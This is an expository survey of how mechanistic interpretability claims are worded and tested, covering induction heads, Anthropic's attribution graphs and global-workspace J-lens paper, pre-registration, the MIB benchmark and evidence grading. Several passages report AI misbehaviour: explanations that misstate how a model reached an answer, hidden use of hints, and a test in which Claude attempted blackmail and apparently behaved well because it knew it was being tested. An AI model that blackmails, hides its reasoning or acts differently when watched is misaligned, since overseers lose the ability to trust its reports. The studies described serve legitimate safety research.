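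Both titles use "world representation", but people often call the result a "world model". Mechanistic Validity considers that phrase inflated because it implies more than "linearly decodable". But "linearly decodable" understates the evidence, since the interventions show that the model also uses the board information. Still, "world model" can suggest that the network simulates future moves, or that chatbots represent the real world in a similar way, and these experiments tested neither. "The model tracks the board and uses it to predict legal moves" is just as clear and doesn't go beyond the evidence.

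### Induction heads and graded claims

Induction heads copy the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. They depend on a head in an earlier layer that gives each token information about the token before it. After a second "A", an induction head can therefore search for a token that follows an "A".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models, which is the ability to use information in the prompt without changing the model's weights. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about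 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes six arguments and rates the evidence from each, by type of model, for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
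| Making induction heads easier to form makes in-context learning appear earlier | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No rating |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | No rating | No rating | Plausibility |
| The weights show how the heads work, and the mechanism could extend to harder tasks | Weak, mechanistic | No rating | No rating |
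| Small and large models look alike on the same measurements | No rating | No rating | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads contribute at least some in-context learning as strong and causal in small models, with or without MLPs, and as medium in large models.

The architectural experiment is a good test because it could have failed. One-layer models can't normally form induction heads, which need a head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that a head could match on the previous token directly, and one-layer models then developed in-context learning too. The evidence about abstract tasks comes from a few selected heads in a 40-layer model. One of them copied random sequences and also attended to the corresponding words when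 the model translated between English, French and German.

The large-model column has no rating for ablation because Olsson and colleagues had not ablated heads in their full-scale models. They also noted that the timing could have another explanation, since other mechanisms that combine several heads might form at the same point in training and matter more than induction heads in large models.

### Where the correction fell

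*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. An FV head carries information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples. If the model became more likely to give the right answer, the head scored highly.

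They then ablated each kind of head and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. They repeated the ablations while sparing the top 2% of the other kind, because some heads scored highly on both measures. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way did about as little harm as ablating random heads, while ablating FV heads still did substantial harm. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

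The correction therefore applies partly to the claim with the weakest original ratings, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. But Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much loss fell over a text, whereas Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy after worked examples. When Yin and Steinhardt used the loss measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as model size increased. Olsson and colleagues had explained their choice of measure, but their table has no column for other meanings of "in-context learning".

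Yin and Steinhardt also report a result that fits poorly with a better-rated part of the table. In models below 160 million parameters, ablating either kind of head had no significant effect on the older measure compared with ablating random heads. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier ablations, which used different models and didn't exclude the FV heads.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 and function vector (FV) heads around step 16,000, and many FV heads began as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps a model learn the more complex FV mechanism, but they label this a conjecture. They have not tested what happens if induction heads are missing during training.

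Other studies make it hard to replace "induction heads do it" with "FV heads do it":

- Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that removing induction heads harmed the recall of lists in order, learned from examples, more than removing random heads did.
- Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. When they ablated ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.
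- Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found that models that reuse layers, or grow by duplicating them, rely more on induction heads than ordinary models do, both for learning from examples and for predicting later tokens.

The narrower claim, that two heads work together to copy repeated text, has held up much better. Mechanistic Validity calls it the gold standard for mechanisms in real models.

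A paper can word one claim carefully and overstate another in the same passage. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) concludes only that induction circuits are "causally implicated" in in-context learning, because ablating an MLP layer did at least as much damage as ablating the top induction head. But the same passage begins by stating that induction heads support copying in every model examined. Although all eight models had heads with the right attention pattern, ablation had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family.

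### Anthropic's long reports

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied one method to a series of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoder features and drew attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In other case studies, the model chose a rhyme before writing the line, and explained its arithmetic in a way that didn't match how it had reached the answer.

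Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples were successes. Even in those cases, they added, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. This gives readers a rough idea of how much selection took place, which *Zoom In* did not give for its circuits. The figure doesn't mean that people understand a quarter of the model's behaviour, because "satisfying" was the researchers' own judgement and the prompts were not a random sample. The interventions are good evidence for the particular cases, but supporting a general claim that Claude plans ahead when it writes would require counting how often it does so.

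In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In neuroscience, a global workspace is a limited store of information that many parts of the brain can use. To look for an equivalent in Claude, they measured how small changes to a layer's activations affect what the model says immediately or later, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a direction for each token in the vocabulary. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe.

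The 2026 paper relies more on comparisons over many trials. In one experiment, the model thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and used each part to swap one item for another. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder scaled to the same size. This is strong evidence that the J-space matters for what the model reports, and not only in a few well-chosen examples.

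Gurnee and colleagues also state specific limits. The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they don't consider the lens sufficient for detecting dangerous plans. They write that some readouts make no sense to them, but they haven't measured how often this happens. The 2025 report's rough figure of a quarter was more informative on this point.

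The title says that these representations "form a global workspace", while the text says they have many of its functions but only some of its structure. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, makes stronger claims than the paper. It says that Claude will tell you what is in its J-space if you ask what it is thinking about, but in the paper's experiment with inserted thoughts, the model reported the right concept in most trials, not all. The summary also describes Claude without its J-space as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", while the paper's introduction says that the model struggles with more complex reasoning. The summary does mention the single-token limit and says that the experiments don't show that Claude has feelings or experiences.

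### What outside readers made of the workspace

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the paper, and it was revised before publication in response to some of their questions. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, called the finding a landmark. They objected that an early draft hadn't shown ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which early layers represented an ambiguous input as ambiguous and later layers settled on one reading. Dehaene and Naccache still did not consider ignition fully demonstrated.

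In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda, who leads a rival team at Google DeepMind, was most persuaded by the interventions on intermediate steps. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the intermediate step is France, and swapping its direction changes the answer. He considered whether "France" and "Paris" might just share a general direction for French things. Swapping either should then work about equally well, but in the relevant layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate step worked much better. When his team repeated the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

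Nanda was less convinced by an experiment in which Claude began to attempt blackmail after researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Anthropic suggested that Claude had originally behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested. Nanda pointed out that removing these directions may also stop the model from writing the words, which could change what it does next, though he still expected some real effect. He judged the lens useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them.

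### Two research cultures

In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explain why norms for such claims differ. Researchers in natural language processing had studied the insides of language models for years, publishing mainly in refereed venues. A newer community with close ties to AI safety grew up around Distill, company research sites and online forums. "Mechanistic" can mean that a study seeks a causal explanation, that it looks inside a model at all, or only that the researchers belong to the newer community, so readers can infer little about the evidence from the word alone.

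Informal posts have advantages. Nanda published his review and partial replication without waiting for a conference, and he says he chose some of the sample outputs because they were illustrative. Readers can also see authors change their minds, as in the comments under *Causal Scrubbing*. Formal presentation does not by itself make a report reliable, since the AI-written reports that MechEvalAgent checked could contradict their own results.

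The disadvantage is that people repeating a claim can easily leave out its caveats. Nanda's review includes early evidence that Qwen uses Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" when interpreting an ambiguous sentence, but he calls the results preliminary and says he hasn't ruled out other explanations. Cammarata's figure of 90% clean neurons is also much easier to quote than the conditions he attached to it.

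Claims in comments need checking too. A reader commenting on Nanda's review reported a test, planned in advance, of whether the J-lens could detect a model that used hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the reader had required for success. On control inputs with nothing to find, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader described as chance. But the reported interval was 0.532 to 0.659, so if chance was 0.5, the lens was detecting something in the controls too.

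## Proposed rules for stating and testing claims

Several researchers have proposed rules because careful wording is otherwise left to each author's choice. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos asked for falsifiable hypotheses. Newer proposals would require authors to list the assumptions behind a claim, decide in advance what would count as failure, enter a method in a shared benchmark, or accept public review and a grade.

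### Stating the assumptions

In May 2026 Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu proposed a disclosure rule, borrowed from economics, in *Position*. Economists who claim that a training scheme raises wages usually state what has to be true for their data to show this. For example, they may have to assume that people who joined the scheme would otherwise have earned the same as people who didn't. Lin and Liu want the same from anyone who makes a causal claim about a network. The author would have to:

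- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the strategy that is supposed to single out this explanation
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
- for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it
- discuss what follows if the assumptions fail

A numbered list of assumptions for the IOI circuit would have three items: the circuit contains every route to the answer, patching doesn't activate a parallel route, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' own results count against the first two, because the circuit failed their hardest completeness tests and the backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. The list would have put these problems next to the main claim, which is a good argument for the rule, and would have added about a page to the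 paper.

Lin and Liu have weaker evidence that such a rule is needed. One of them examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions informally. None had what Lin and Liu count as a falsifiability test. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so in part.

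Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, so they had little chance of finding such a section in the main text. Their agreement on whether papers at least partly disclosed their assumptions was also low, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules could equally explain it.

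Some of their summaries are wrong. They write that Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work on sparse autoencoders attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but that work studied a one-layer transformer. They say the IOI study patched 10 heads, although its circuit has 26. They also fault Wang and colleagues for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later, and don't mention that Wang and colleagues made completeness one of their criteria. These mistakes hardly affect the finding about dedicated sections in the ten papers, which anyone can check from the headings, but they are a reason to distrust the judgements that required closer reading.

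Joshi and colleagues tried a different kind of audit, comparing the wording of a claim with the strength of the method behind it. This could catch a paper that lists its assumptions but still overclaims. They used language models to place 186 claims from 50 papers on Pearl's scale of association, intervention and counterfactual, and people coded about 25 of the claims for comparison. Because the models were all trained on the same literature, Joshi and colleagues treat agreement among them only as a check on consistency.

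### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

Pre-registering a study means writing down the hypothesis, the analysis and the criteria for success before seeing the results, as in clinical trials. This prevents researchers from changing the criteria afterwards or reporting only the analysis that worked. For instance, before comparing thousands of indirect object identification (IOI) analyses, Mahale wrote two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

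*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how a fixed rule can stop researchers from claiming an attractive result. The study tests whether a model draws on whatever caused its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the cue.

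Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represents which option the cue named. He then removed that direction and measured how the start of the explanation changed, as a share of the change from actually naming a different option. For comparison, he fitted a second direction in the same way after shuffling the labels, so that it carried no information about the cue. The main criterion was

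R = |effect of the shuffled direction| / |effect of the cue direction|

and the upper end of R's 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.50. He fixed this limit before opening the test data.

Llama-3.2-3B did not meet the limit. The cue direction explained about 95% of the variance in the differences between activations. Removing it had a clear but tiny effect, 0.28% of the natural change. This was reliably larger than the effect of a random direction with similar geometry, so a researcher who had used only that control could have reported success. But the shuffled direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh concluded only that this test had not established a causal role for the cue, since the model might use the information in some other way.

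A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion for one of the two kinds of intervention. However, the edits along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those along one control direction and roughly twelve times as large as those along the other, which could explain the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reported both the passing result and the difference in edit size, and did not change the rule.

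A threshold set in advance can still be too loose. One study required the control's effect to stay within 10% of the natural change, and all four models passed this check every time. But the largest cue effect in the study was only 0.28%, so a control could have passed even if its effect were many times larger than the cue's.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) sets four thresholds for explaining a small transformer that takes strings of brackets and outputs, among other things, how deeply they are nested.

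| What McCann measured | Limit | Result | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | A real failure, at 1.74 times the limit |
| Difference between the network's weights and those of the explanation | Below 0.001 | 0 | A pass by construction, because the explanation was the network itself with labels added |
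| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | A pass by construction, because the prediction method is mathematically equivalent to the measurement |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of ablating a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | A pass by construction, for the same reason |

McCann reported the failure as a near miss instead of loosening the limit, and traced most of it to the output for nesting depth. He also said that the three passes were trivial. The failed test compares outputs, so it shows that the network is slightly imprecise but gives little evidence about its mechanism.

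The plan originally specified a simpler way of predicting the effects of patching, but on five trained networks those predictions had correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 with the measurements. McCann then switched to the method that passes automatically and kept the limit of 0.99, which no longer tested anything.

The tests became informative when McCann applied the explanation of one network to four others trained from different random seeds. The outputs of three matched it closely enough. But in every case the weights differed by more than 260 times the limit, and the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. These failures led him to the paper's main finding, that separately trained networks can hold similar information in coordinate systems rotated relative to each other.

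Pre-registration suits a single planned analysis better than it suits the usual practice of looking at results as they come in and deciding what to try next. If someone applies a test with a 5% false-positive rate to five separate batches of prompts and stops at the first success, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adapts statistical methods that remain valid however often researchers check their results, which would let them keep exploring without this increase in false positives.

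### Rewriting a claim about head 9.9

Lee and colleagues say a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success and failure. The statement "head 9.9 copies the indirect object to the output" names a unit but includes neither predicted effects of an intervention nor criteria for success and failure. Here is one way to make it testable.

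| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Scope | GPT-2 small, on 1,000 IOI sentences from 100 new templates, with names that nobody used when finding the head |
| Intervention | Replace the head's output at the last position with its output on the same sentence with "Alice" instead of "Mary", and hold all later components at their normal outputs |
| Prediction | The score of "Alice" rises relative to the score of "Mary" |
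| Control | Make the same replacement for each of the 118 heads outside the circuit |
| Threshold | The prediction holds in more than 90% of sentences, and the average rise is larger than for 95% of the control heads |
| Refuting result | The prediction holds in fewer than 90% of sentences, or more than 5% of the control heads have at least as large an effect |
| Main assumption | The head's direct effect on the output reflects its role. If it works mainly through later components, the test will miss most of what it does |

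The intervention is useful because its result would differ if the head had another role. If the head only lowered the score of "John", or raised the scores of all names equally, the intervention would barely change the gap between "Alice" and "Mary".

The 90% threshold is a judgement, and a pilot on the old templates could show whether it is reasonable. With 1,000 independent sentences, the margin of error near 90% is about 2 percentage points, so the author should also agree in advance to call a result of 89% or 91% undecided. The real margin is wider because sentences from one template resemble each other, so the test uses many templates.

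Passing the test would support the role label on IOI sentences, but it wouldn't show that the model needs the head, because the test prevents the backup heads from responding.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Methods are hard to compare when researchers each design their own tests. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common set of tasks and models for comparing them. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find variables, such as the carry in addition. The tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Entrants upload their results, and the organisers score them on a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

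Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition based on the benchmark. In the circuit track, a circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that activations from another prompt replace everything. If the model scores 3.5, the empty circuit −3.5 and the circuit 2.8, then f is 6.3/7, or 0.9. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and receives two scores:

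- **CPR** (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and 1. Zero is best.

Suppose f is 0.5 for half the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half. CPR is then 1, the same as for circuits that match the model perfectly, while CMD is 0.5. CPR increases as circuits favour the right answer more strongly, even when they favour it more than the model does, whereas CMD is best when they favour it as strongly as the model does.

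For IOI in GPT-2 small, the best CPR in the competition was 2.43, from a combination of four methods. Its circuits therefore favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model does. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers, but an explanation of the model has to include them. The same combination had a CMD of 0.03. Circuits that match the model this closely can't also have a CPR of 2.43, so the two scores must come from different circuits.

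Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depends on the score. Some of the leading methods differ by only 0.01 on CMD, and the private test set for one task has just 50 questions, so small differences in rank mean little. The rankings also don't measure whether anyone has correctly described what a circuit's components do.

In the variable track, an entry with a non-linear map beat distributed alignment search on most of the variables it attempted. Arad and colleagues warn that such a map may have learned the variable instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests it could. The benchmark doesn't yet include a control for this, such as an untrained network.

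### Reviewing claims after publication

Lan and colleagues propose extending review beyond the decision to publish, through a website where people can post replications, failed experiments, partial results and small corrections, and comment on each other's posts at any time. Contributors would build up a public record of their reviews, as programmers do with code. The proposal aims to give researchers some credit for checking results, which seldom leads to a paper.

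They point out that much of this checking already happens where few people see it. For example, a comment on a forum post about IOI reported that the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference under causal scrubbing. Their opening example is the dispute over group multiplication, which lasted until a third team published a new paper.

The website would also track what each claim depends on. For example, the claim that 26 heads suffice for IOI would link to the 87% faithfulness score, and that score would link to the decision to use average activations as replacements. When Miller and colleagues showed how much the choice of replacement matters, everyone following the claim would have received a warning. Useful lessons, such as using several kinds of corrupted prompt, would become written guidelines that users could debate and revise.

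Lan and colleagues also built a small tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation against a list of criteria. It passed a toy account of the IOI circuit on most criteria but flagged the lack of results from several random starts. But a tool that only reads the text will miss many problems, as Bai and colleagues found when they stopped their reviewing agent from running code.

### Grading the evidence

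Mechanistic Validity grades claims by the kinds of evidence behind them. Its five grades, described in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, resemble the ones that doctors use to rate medical evidence:

1. **Proposed:** the claim is precise and testable, but nobody has tested it causally.
2. **Causally suggestive:** disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour more than disrupting random components does.
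3. **Mechanistically supported:** the mechanism is also sufficient, and disrupting it affects this behaviour much more than others.
4. **Triangulated:** methods with different weaknesses agree.
5. **Validated:** the account is complete within a stated scope and has made a new numerical prediction that came true.

Two further verdicts are "underdetermined", for evidence that fits several accounts equally well, and "disconfirmed", for evidence against the claim. A claim has to meet every condition of a grade to receive it, so strong evidence of one kind can't make up for a gap elsewhere. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects a single overall score because two circuits with the same score could have very different strengths. Each verdict also includes the best and worst evidence, the scope, and what the claim would need to reach the next grade.

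The IOI circuit is only causally suggestive on this scale. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, the causal evidence is strongest on whether the circuit is necessary and sufficient, and weakest on whether it is specific to the task. An author who wanted a higher grade could therefore test whether ablating the circuit's 26 heads harms IOI much more than other tasks.

The framework is still inconsistent, so two graders may disagree. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* ranks "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported", the reverse of the order above. It also says that no published work has been validated, but Mechanistic Validity elsewhere grades the account of modular addition as "validated". That grade seems too generous because it requires explaining every component, and Nanda and colleagues didn't explain how the MLP layer computes its output.

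### Objections

The most practical objection is that listing assumptions takes little work, but testing some claims takes a great deal. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows that the amount depends on how a claim is worded. A single example can establish that some circuit of at most 26 heads is sufficient, but establishing that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out all the smaller ones. The amount of data needed also grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so halving that distance quadruples the data. The paper suggests using a pilot to estimate the resources required, then registering the claim together with its budget. An author without the resources to test the stronger claim could then make the weaker one.

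Others think it is too early for rules. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can start as drafts, and that general methods such as activation patching will outlast particular tools. The field's history partly supports the critics. If a rule adopted in 2022 had required high faithfulness when activations are replaced with their averages, it would have committed the field to a measure that later proved fragile. A rule requiring papers to state what they used as replacements would still be useful. Disclosure rules are therefore safer to adopt early than rules that prescribe a method.

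Checklists can also create false confidence. McCann's project could have met three of four checklist items with tests that could not fail, and readers know this only because he told them. Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill an assumptions section with stock phrases, and want reviewers to look for substance. Lan and colleagues add that meeting a guideline should count as one piece of evidence, never as proof. Reviewers could ask what result would have caused a project to fail each item.

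Authors may also learn to satisfy a rule without improving their evidence. A private test set stops them from tuning a method to the test prompts, but they could still pursue a high CPR with circuits that are unlike the model. The disclosure rule is easier to avoid because it applies only to causal claims, and Lin and Liu let authors describe their results in other terms instead. Eight of the ten abstracts Lin and Liu examined only implied their causal claims, so reviewers would often have to decide whether the rule applied.

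### Adoption so far

The benchmark has had the most visible use. Four teams entered ten methods in the 2025 competition, and the leaderboard is still open. One of the three teams in the circuit track included two of the competition's organisers, so not all the entries came from outsiders. Many entries covered only some of the models and tasks.

Lan and colleagues presented their proposal at ACL, a major conference on language processing, in July 2026, but the website did not yet have any users. Studies by Mahale, McCann and Eftekharizadeh show that a researcher working alone can set criteria in advance.

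In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem, along with hand-picked examples and missing baselines. They mentioned Lan and colleagues' call for a shared platform, though Barez also co-wrote that proposal. They also proposed their own framework, which would test methods jointly on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and how well people can understand the result.
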